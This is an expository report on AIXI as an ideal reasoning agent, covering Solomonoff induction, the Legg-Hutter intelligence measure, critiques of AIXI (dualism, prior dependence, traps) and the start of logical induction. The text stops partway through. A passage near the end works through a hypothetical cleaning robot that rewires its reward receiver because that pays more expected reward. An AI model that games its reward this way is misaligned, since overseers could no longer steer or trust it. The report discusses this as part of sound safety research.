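# Replacing AIXI as the ideal agent: logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and reflective-oracle agents

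## What is AIXI, and how can an ideal agent serve as a standard?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in an unknown world and has unlimited time to calculate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which initially gives more weight to simpler explanations, with Richard Bellman's theory of how to make a series of decisions. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as an upper limit on what a learning agent could achieve. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called it the gold standard that practical programs should aim for.

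Other researchers have found faults in this ideal and proposed replacements. Logical induction describes a reasoner that does not yet know every consequence of its own beliefs. Infra-Bayesianism describes an agent whose hypotheses need not include the true world. Reflective oracles let an agent reason about worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. This report starts with AIXI because all three are in some way responses to it.

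### Agents, environments and priors

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever responds to them. In each cycle the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward (a number that indicates how well the agent is doing). The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that specifies the next action for every possible history, and a good policy collects a lot of reward over the agent's lifetime.

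*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a guessing game. Someone tosses two fifty-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, "one head" is right half the time and the other two guesses are right a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess one head every round. A policy's value is its expected reward, which for the best policy is fifty cents a round. Regret is the reward that a specified comparison policy would have earned minus the reward the player earned. A player who always guesses "no heads" accumulates an average regret of twenty-five cents a round relative to the best policy.

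If the coins are biased, a different guess may be best, and the player has to find that out from the results. This takes a prior, which is an assignment of probabilities to the candidate environments before any evidence comes in. Bayesian updating then shifts probability towards the candidates that predicted well. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, set out the rule for whole environments. Stripped of its reference to the history, it reads

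$$w_{\text{new}}(\nu)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e).$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the weight on environment $\nu$, and $\nu(e)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gave to the percept $e$ that the agent received. The mixture $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi, which gives AIXI its name) is the weighted average of the predictions of all the candidate environments.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

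An agent that knows nothing about its world still needs a prior. Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a computer could express and favouring the short ones. Legg and Hutter defend this preference with an intelligence-test puzzle that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

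To make "simpler" exact, take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output starts with the string $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Coin flips produce a particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs contribute most of the sum. The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, and $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$.

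The case for this prior rests on a theorem about its mistakes. Suppose a program of $k$ bits generates the sequence. That program alone contributes about $2^{-k}$ to $M$ for every stretch of the sequence, however long, so the probability that $M$ gives to the whole sequence never falls below a constant times $2^{-k}$. But that probability is the product of the probabilities that $M$ gave to each symbol in turn. A product with a floor under it has room for only so many bad factors. Taking logarithms, and using $1-p\le\ln(1/p)$, gives the bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*:

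$$\sum_{n}\bigl(1-M(\omega_n\mid\omega_{<n})\bigr)\;\le\;k\ln 2+O(1).$$

Each term is one minus the probability $M$ gave to the symbol that came next. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the terms sum to at most about 693, plus a constant, even if the sequence is infinite. If the sequence is random and a $k$-bit program computes its true probabilities, the expected sum of squared differences between $M$'s predictions and those probabilities is at most about $0.35k$, again plus a constant.

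The bound covers whole sequences and weakens when only part of a sequence is regular. For example, a stream might consist of films, each followed by a label that marks it as colour or black-and-white. The labelling rule is short, but no short program predicts the films. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the sum of the errors on the regular part of such a mixed sequence can grow without limit, though very slowly, while the sum of their squares stays finite.

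Some programs print a few symbols and then print nothing more, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities of the possible next symbols may therefore add up to less than the probability of the string so far. A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. It satisfies $\nu(x)\ge\sum_a\nu(xa)$, where $a$ ranges over the possible next symbols. The standard theory in effect treats the missing probability as the end of all reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction half the time. If each cycle's reward counts half as much as the one before, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value only 2/3. They add that the missing probability could just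 as naturally represent ignorance of what comes next. Solomonoff's $M$ is a semimeasure, and up to a constant factor it equals a mixture of all the lower semicomputable ones, meaning those that some algorithm can approximate from below with guesses that never decrease.

### The AIXI rule

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. AIXI also acts, so its programs take the agent's actions as input and print percepts. For a lifetime of $m$ cycles, Hutter writes the action in cycle $k$ in one line:

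$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of every program $q$ that would turn the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_m$ into the observations and rewards $o_1r_1,\ldots,o_mr_m$. The percepts up to cycle $k-1$ have already happened, so any program that would have printed something else drops out. AIXI has no separate learning procedure, because discarding these programs amounts to Bayesian updating.

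The square bracket holds the reward still to come. The sums and maxima to its left alternate in the order events will occur. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum assumes that the agent will choose its best action once it has seen what came before. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, with the opponent's replies in place of the averages. The $\arg\max$ at the far left picks the first action of the best plan.

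In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) define AIXI as a policy that is optimal in the mixture $\xi$ of all lower semicomputable environments. They also note that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, with a small total error as in Solomonoff's theorem, but in general does not learn the value of actions it never tries.

### A worked example

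Suppose that only two environments are possible. Each lasts two cycles and has a left lever and a right lever. In the first cycle, neither lever gives a reward, and a lamp lights up red or green regardless of which lever the agent pulls. In the second cycle, one lever gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. Environment A has a 3-bit program, its left lever gives the reward, and its lamp shows green with probability 1/8. Environment B has a 5-bit program, its right lever gives the reward, and its lamp always shows green. In the first cycle, the agent sees the lamp light up green.

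| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from program length | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Share of total weight before the lamp | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Probability of green | 1/8 | 1 |
| Weight after green | 1/64 | 1/32 |
| Share of total weight after green | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Before the lamp came on, the left lever had an expected reward of 0.8. Now it has 1/3 and the right lever has 2/3, so the agent pulls the right lever, even though the hypothesis favoring the left one started with four times the weight because it was simpler.

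The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all environments, which may not be the best action in the most likely one. If the left lever also gave a reward of 0.6 in environment B, its expected reward would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.6, or about 0.73, and the agent would pull left even though it still considered B twice as likely as A. In a longer game, an action's expected reward would also include the later reward gained from what it reveals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI explores only where it expects the knowledge to bring reward later.

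### From an agent to a scale

Legg and Hutter turned this machinery into a measure of intelligence. Their informal definition is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version adds up a policy's value in every computable environment, with more weight on the simple ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

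In the lever game, a small version of this score is 1/8 of a policy's value in A plus 1/32 of its value in B. Always pulling left in the second cycle scores 8/64, and always pulling right scores 2/64. The AIXI rule, which pulls left after red and right after green, earns 7/8 in A and 1 in B, for a score of 9/64. Doing the reverse scores 1/64. The AIXI rule scores highest even though it does worse in A than always pulling left. Genewein and colleagues give this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal: other agents can beat it in particular environments, but none has a higher average under the prior.

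The general proof is hardly longer. Expected reward is a weighted sum over possible histories, and the mixture $\xi$ gives each history the weighted sum of the probabilities that the separate environments give it. It follows that averaging a policy's values over environments is the same as taking its value in the mixture:

$$\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V_\nu^\pi=V_\xi^\pi.$$

The left side is the Legg-Hutter score, provided both sides use the same environments and weights. AIXI is defined as a policy that maximises the right side, so no policy can score higher.

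This result makes AIXI usable as a standard, since every other policy falls short of the maximum by a definite amount. But AIXI gets the highest score because it shares a prior with the measure, so the score is no reason to favor AIXI for anyone who doubts that prior. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate hypothesis, as a justification for the measure.

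Real agents need not become more like AIXI, even if it sets an upper limit on their performance. AIXI Labs, a safety research group that studies AIXI variants as models of superintelligence, believes that agents trained by reward over long horizons do converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though it acknowledges that the claim needs more rigour. A commenter on the group's founding announcement objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem, because developers use reward to draw out the behaviour they want, whereas AIXI's whole goal is reward. If the commenter is right, AIXI still bounds how much reward a system could collect, but a high score would be weak evidence that the system does what its developers intended.

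### Four requirements for a grading standard

A grading standard is an ideal or criterion for judging how good a real, computable system is. Legg and Hutter list about a dozen properties that a measure of intelligence should have. Four requirements in the spirit of that list matter most for comparing AIXI with its rivals.

1. The standard is well defined. Two people who apply it to the same behaviour should reach the same verdict. Hutter points out that once someone fixes the possible actions and percepts, the machine $U$ and the lifetime $m$, the formula determines what AIXI does. The trouble lies in fixing $U$. Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

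2. It ranks finite, computable behaviour. Every system that anyone will grade is a program with a finite track record. A criterion that describes only the infinite long run cannot separate two such records, because any finite run of blunders is compatible with perfect conduct afterwards. The Legg-Hutter measure does better here, at least on paper. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent which keeps a simple table of which actions paid off outranks one that acts at random, that remembering two steps instead of one raises the score, and that planning two steps ahead raises it again. The chess computer Deep Blue falls below the simplest table-keeper, since it can do nothing but play chess.

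3. It does not reward behaviour we would call a mistake. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks of each one, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, and on the thirteenth yes the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A dim player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. A standard that looked only at the outcome in this one world would grade the dim player higher. Averaging over many environments, with the simple ones counting most, is meant to give the credit back to the sensible choice.

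4. Real systems can approach it, and observers can tell that they are doing so. Nobody can compute the Legg-Hutter score exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that the same holds for randomness: mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity at all, and then test for as many regularities as they can. To define randomness by a fixed set of tests would be worse, because someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. That is a good defence of an uncomputable definition, but a grader still needs the tests. Legg and Hutter suggest generating programs at random, using them as environments and weighting the results by program length, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) makes a first attempt at a practical metric for real agents. Getting closer to AIXI is possible in principle as well. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms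 that are guaranteed to improve towards it with more computation, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each steady step of progress.

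## What is wrong with AIXI as a standard?

Critics have found five main defects in AIXI. The first is dualism, which places the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by actions and percepts. The second is unrealizability, which means that the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Third, AIXI has unlimited computation, so it knows every consequence of its beliefs. The fourth is prior dependence, which means that AIXI's behaviour can depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. This matters most in worlds with traps (actions that put good outcomes permanently out of reach). Fifth, AIXI's goal covers only the rewards it receives. There are strong theorems about unrealizability and prior dependence. The arguments about dualism and goals are mostly informal, and the most famous claim about AIXI has not been proved.

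### Dualism

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains dualism with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect him. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. Every real machine is instead in the position of Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. No clean line separates her inputs and outputs from everything else. She is smaller than her world, so no fully detailed model of it fits in her head. She is made of the same kind of parts as the things around her, and those parts can break or change.

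Simply adding the agent to its own model creates a new problem. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that knows its own program may work out that it will take the ten. It then gives taking the five a probability of zero, so its expected reward given that it takes the five is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. AIXI avoids this because its model treats its actions as inputs from outside.

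An agent that reasons by proof can do worse, taking $5 when it could have taken $10. Suppose it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof where x is larger, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. P would then be true, because the agent would get 5, and any claim about what happens if it takes the ten holds trivially when it doesn't take the ten. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if we can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then we can prove P itself. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the five.

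### The anvil and the irradiated robot

The best-known criticism of AIXI comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *anvil problem* quotes his prediction that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", because it cannot conceive of an outside event that changes its own calculations.

The reason is correct, since nothing in AIXI's formula represents the machine that evaluates it. But the prediction does not follow. AIXI explores only when it expects a reward for doing so, and it can represent something close to death: a world that gives no reward forever once the anvil lands. Critics answer that this hypothesis will get little weight. A program that prints ordinary pictures until the anvil lands and blank ones afterwards needs extra code for the switch, and the agent has so far seen no evidence that favours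 the longer program.

AIXI researchers reply that experience can provide the missing evidence. Engineers could fit the robot with sensors that lower its reward when something strikes its body, much as pain teaches a child. People who cannot feel pain injure themselves badly even though they know they have bodies. On this view, the anvil is an ordinary trap, and an agent that learns by trial and error can fall into it with or without a model of itself. Nobody has proved whether a well-trained AIXI would drop the anvil on itself.

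Suppose AIXI controls a robot arm that presses one of two levers, and radiation reverses its command half the time when the arm is near a radioactive source. If the history records the lever that the arm pressed, AIXI sees each press have its usual result. It treats the unwanted presses as if someone else had briefly taken control, so it learns nothing bad about the source and has no reason to avoid it.

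Now suppose the history records the lever that AIXI chose, and a camera shows what the arm did. One hypothesis is that commands go wrong 1% of the time everywhere, and another is that they go wrong half the time near the source. If 10 of 20 presses near the source go wrong, the evidence favours the second hypothesis by about $10^{14}$ to one. AIXI will then keep away from the source if reversed commands reduce its reward. This needs no new theory, because an environment combined with a computable rule for scrambling commands is another computable environment. An agent that has seen slight damage scramble a few commands has reason to expect that an anvil would scramble all of them.

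Even so, this agent learns only that something can come between its choices and their effects. It never considers that a machine produces those choices. For example, a trading partner might deal only with computers that run cool. AIXI's definition makes it weigh every program before every action, and none of its actions can change that. It may learn that the partner always refuses, but no amount of experience would let it compute less and run cooler.

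### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI's guarantees apply when its hypotheses include the true environment. Those hypotheses never include a world that computes AIXI's own choices, which can be proved by contradiction.

1. AIXI's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments. Suppose one of them contained a copy of AIXI and displayed which of two actions the copy would choose after any history.
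2. A computer could then find that choice. It would approximate the probability of each display from below and wait until one rose above one half. Such approximations never fall, so the answer would be final. An ordinary program could therefore compute what AIXI does.
3. Now let AIXI guess the bits of a sequence, with a reward for each correct guess and no concern for later rewards. A second program could run the first one, see what AIXI was about to guess, and print the opposite bit. AIXI would be wrong every time.
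4. But the second program is an ordinary program too, so Solomonoff's bound limits AIXI's total error on its output. Each wrong guess means that AIXI gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one half to the total. AIXI can therefore be wrong only finitely often, which contradicts step 3.

The mixture $\xi$ is lower semicomputable, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI is not in this hypothesis class because it has to compare actions using conditional probabilities, which are ratios of two numbers. As the approximations of both numbers rise, their ratio can rise or fall, so no program can determine when to commit to an action.

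Making the hypotheses more powerful is not enough to include the predictor among them. One could let every program consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. But Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that if the oracle's answers are fixed, the best predictor for this larger class is again too hard to compute, even with that oracle. Reflective oracles avoid this problem because they sometimes answer at random.

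The gap matters most when agents have to predict each other. Meulemans and colleagues describe a regress in which I predict your behaviour, which depends on your prediction of mine, which depends on my prediction of yours, and so on. An agent has a grain of truth if it gives positive prior probability to the true environment, including the other agents in it. AIXI has no grain of truth in a world with a second AIXI. It might still do well there, but its usual guarantees do not apply.

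Real systems have a simpler version of the problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent much smaller than its world cannot include the true world among its hypotheses, even if everything in that world is computable.

### Joint AIXI

An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this agent joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. When announcing the paper, Wyeth (2025) wrote that he had found no solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent.

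Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history of actions and percepts. If $h$ is the history so far and $a$ the latest action, the weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ becomes

$$w_\nu(h,a)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)},$$

where $\xi_U$ is the universal mixture over whole histories. In ordinary AIXI only percepts change the weights. In joint AIXI a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions. Suppose one hypothesis gives probability 0.9 to the agent going left, and a second gives it 0.1. By going left, the agent multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by nine before it has seen any result.

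Wyeth and Hutter then consider one of the simplest possible environments, in which the reward equals the action, either 0 or 1. They prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn this if an adversary picks the actions. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor avoids this failure because its mixture gives the environment a fixed positive weight.

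This result rests on a theorem about sequences such as 00 11 11 00 11, in which the first bit of each pair can be anything and the second repeats it. Solomonoff's bound does not cover such sequences, because the free bits may not be the output of any program. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that on some of them, the probability that Solomonoff's $M$ gives to the repeated bit does not converge to 1.

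The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence stops, and very little of the problem comes from probability given to the wrong bit. We can build a string $z$ after which $M$ gives stopping a high probability. We choose a number $n$, start with $z$ empty, and approximate $M$ from below. Whenever $M(z0)$ or $M(z1)$ rises above $2^{-n}$, we extend $z$ with the other bit. Each extension leaves behind a branch with probability above $2^{-n}$, so the process ends after fewer than $2^n$ extensions. The two continuations of the final $z$ then have a combined probability of at most $2^{1-n}$. But $n$ is all we need to know to run this process, so $z$ has a short description and $M(z)$ is fairly large.

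For $n=20$, a simple code for $n$ takes about 9 bits. Ignoring constants, $M(z)$ is about 1/500, while the two continuations together have probability at most about 1/500,000. Under $M$, $z$ therefore has about one chance in a thousand of continuing. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an infinite sequence and double every bit. $M$ repeatedly assigns at least a fixed share of its probability to the resulting sequence stopping between the two copies of a bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think this failure occurs for some universal semimeasures but not for all.

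Normalisation removes this problem. The normalised predictor divides the probabilities of the two possible next bits by their sum, so it assigns no probability to the sequence stopping. Lattimore and colleagues proved that its predictions converge to the correct value on every bit that a computable rule fixes, whatever the other bits are, as long as the rule gives an output on every input. Their proof relied on an unpublished result, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov have since found bounds by a different route. For a $k$-bit rule that labels inputs within a set time limit, the sum of squared errors grows no faster than $k^3$, up to logarithmic factors. Their bound for general patterns is exponential in $k$.

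Wyeth and Hutter conclude that a normalised joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Whether this also holds for random environments remains open, although Kusum has proved a similar result for a predictor built on a reflective oracle.

Nobody knows whether joint AIXI's choices would ever trigger the failure. Any action sequence that triggers it must be uncomputable, because Solomonoff's bound covers computable histories, but an agent of this kind need not choose computable actions. Ordinary AIXI's dualism makes it safer in this respect. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that a predictor's total error on the fixed bits stays bounded if it takes the free bits as inputs, as Hutter's predictor does with actions.

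### Unlimited computation

Like Alexei, AIXI may not know which environment it is in, but given the environment, it knows at once what every sequence of actions would do. Suppose a safe opens with the last six digits of the trillionth prime number. A real agent can know this rule and still not know the combination, so it has to decide whether to calculate, guess or do something else. AIXI would know the combination as soon as it knew the rule, so it gives no standard for making a sensible guess before a calculation is finished, or for deciding which calculations are worth doing.

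AIXI's uncomputability is a less serious problem by itself. Leike and Hutter proved that computable policies can score as close to AIXI as we like. A program can store AIXI's choices for the first $k$ cycles in a table and do anything after that. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, a table for ten cycles comes within 1/1024 of AIXI's score. But nobody can fill in the table without AIXI. The score also doesn't depend on the table's size, so a gigantic table scores the same as a short program that computes the same actions.

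### Prior dependence and traps

Changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to the total error of Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can have no such guarantee, because for almost any policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it.

Take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but pays zero forever after the first departure from it. Now form the prior

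$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This mixture is universal because it gives every lower semicomputable environment some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so no evidence can change the share of $\nu$, which stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ if it departs from $\pi$. AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$.

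With $\varepsilon=0.01$, AIXI is 99% sure that any departure from a given policy leads to permanent zero reward, so it keeps following that policy even if the policy earns only 2% of the maximum. It never tries anything that could correct this belief. In a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

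Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Their proof relies on $\xi$ being one of AIXI's hypotheses, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to classes without that property. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ and punishes any departure, and the prior gives the twin far more weight. Changing the hypothesis class to fix unrealizability therefore does not necessarily fix prior dependence.

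The effect on Legg-Hutter scores is severe:

- If AIXI uses a bad enough prior, its score on the original measure can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
- If AIXI keeps its prior and someone rigs the measure, AIXI can score below $\varepsilon$ while another policy scores above $1-\varepsilon$. The rigged measure puts nearly all its weight on a world where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward.
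- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal prior puts its score within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

For an AIXI with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles and two possible actions, one prior makes every policy optimal. The universal Turing machine that defines this prior reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask and flips the agent's action in each cycle where the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so on average the agent's actions make no difference to what it receives.

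A defender of AIXI can call these machines unnatural. The one with the mask has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, which is a good reason to reject it. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. One test of naturalness is whether two machines can run each other's programs with few extra bits. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the original machine's programs. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the original machine mainly needs a description of itself, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which can be short if $\pi$ is simple. Leike and Hutter add that this test only moves the problem to the choice of the original machine. They also report that Markus Müller tried to define a natural machine by how easily machines simulate one another, and proved that the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

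These results show that requiring AIXI's machine to be universal is too weak a condition to determine which agents score well, but they don't show that AIXI would be dogmatic if that machine were an ordinary programming language.

Pareto optimality is another criterion, and it doesn't require choosing a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so the criterion is useless for comparing them. If another policy ever acts differently, some computable environment rewards the original policy's action forever and punishes the other's.

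More exploration helps with bad priors but makes traps more dangerous. Suppose an agent must choose between two identical doors, one leading to full reward forever and the other to none. No evidence available before the choice can tell them apart, so the agent's choice depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent, BayesExp, that explores enough for its average shortfall from the best available value to tend to zero, whatever the universal machine. To do that, it must take actions that it considers very likely to lose it a great deal of reward. It can also meet the criterion by falling into a trap, since the best available value is then close to zero and easy to reach. Bayesian agents avoid this problem in some worlds where they can always recover from mistakes, provided they look far enough ahead.

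### Goals defined only on rewards

Suppose a cleaning robot that runs AIXI receives a reward of 0.7 per cycle for keeping the floors clean. It could instead rewire its reward receiver, which would give it 1 per cycle if it worked and nothing if it failed. If the robot assigns rewiring an 80% chance of success, the expected reward is 0.8 per cycle. AIXI's formula selects the action with the highest expected reward, so the robot rewires the receiver.

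Critics and defenders of AIXI disagree about whether a trained AIXI would ever arrive at such an estimate, and no theorem settles the question. Critics point out that "my reward depends on the trainer's opinion" and "my reward depends on the voltage in my receiver" fit the data equally well until the opinion and the voltage differ, after which the second predicts better. Defenders reply that trainers can punish early attempts to reach the receiver, and that AIXI takes only the risks it expects to increase its reward.

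The problem is more definite for a grading standard. An environment in the Legg-Hutter measure is a program that prints rewards, and nothing in the measure distinguishes a reward that the agent earned from one that it forged. A system that learned to forge its rewards would therefore score higher. Replacing the reward with a goal about percepts would not help much, since an agent that can forge a reward may also be able to forge a camera image. A goal about the floors themselves would require a way to find the floors inside an arbitrary program, but AIXI's formula uses only what the program prints.

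## How does logical induction work?

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to the results of calculations that nobody has finished. AIXI doesn't need such probabilities because it has unlimited computation, but a real reasoner has to guess. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these guesses as prices in a betting market. It requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from the prices while risking only a limited amount, and it gives an algorithm that meets this requirement.

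### Logical uncertainty

Suppose we want to predict a computer's output. We may be uncertain because we haven't seen its input, and only observation can help with that. But we may also be uncertain when we know both the program and its input. For example, the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which we haven't worked out. This is called logical uncertainty, and we can remove it by thinking alone.

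People often handle logical uncertainty sensibly. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the $10^{100}$th digit of π. Most people would give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random. Similarly, a mathematician who has not yet looked for divisors of a large number $N$ might give it a probability of about $1/\ln N$ of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

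Standard probability theory does not allow these guesses. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even, because anything implies a mathematical truth. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is even. A reasoner can therefore obey the rules only if it has already finished every calculation.

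The usual defence of the rules of probability is that people who break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookie who knows a logical fact that the bettor does not know can construct a Dutch book, so this test treats every gap in a person's mathematical knowledge as irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the test by limiting the bookies' computing time.

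The alternative is to act only on what one can prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces logical induction after describing programs that search for a proof within a fixed limit. If such a program finds no proof, it has no way to express partial confidence in the statement.

### The market and its traders

A deductive process is an algorithm that outputs a growing list of sentences, and $D_n$ is the finite list on day $n$. For example, $D_n$ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.

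A market is a computable sequence of prices. On day $n$ it gives each sentence $\phi$ a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1, which we read as the reasoner's probability for $\phi$. A share of $\phi$ is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner has to buy or sell shares at the day's prices, in whatever quantities the traders want.

A trader is a rule that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula that turns that day's prices and all earlier prices into an order, such as "buy 3 shares of $\phi$ and sell 2 shares of $\psi$". If the prices are 0.40 and 0.30, this order costs \$0.60. Orders must vary continuously with prices, so a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader is efficient if the rule produces the formula for day $n$ in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed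 power of $n$.

Traders often hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. To value these shares, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every possible world, where a world labels each sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day $n$ if it makes every sentence in $D_n$ true and its labels fit the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". It need not satisfy any other rule of logic or arithmetic, so it can make the same digit of π both a 7 and an 8 until the deductive process rules this out.

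A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus what its shares are worth there. If $T_i$ is its trade on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, then its plausible net worths are the numbers in the set

$$\bigl\{\,W(T_1+\cdots+T_n)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ plausible on day }n\,\bigr\}.$$

The trader exploits the market if its plausible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its plausible gains eventually exceed any limit.

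Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, the deductive process publishes this sentence on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. By day 9 the trader has spent \$4.50, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worthless. From day 10 on, each share is worth \$1 in every plausible world. By day 1,000 the trader is \$500 ahead in all of them, having never risked more than \$4.50.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose $\phi$ costs \$0.20 and $\psi$ costs \$0.30, and the deductive process proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$" without proving either one. Ten shares of each cost \$5. At least one of the two sentences is now true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least \$10.

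A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits the market relative to the given deductive process. A trader may still take a million dollars from a logical inductor, as long as the trader's total gains stay below some fixed limit or it risks unlimited losses.

### Pricing the digits of π

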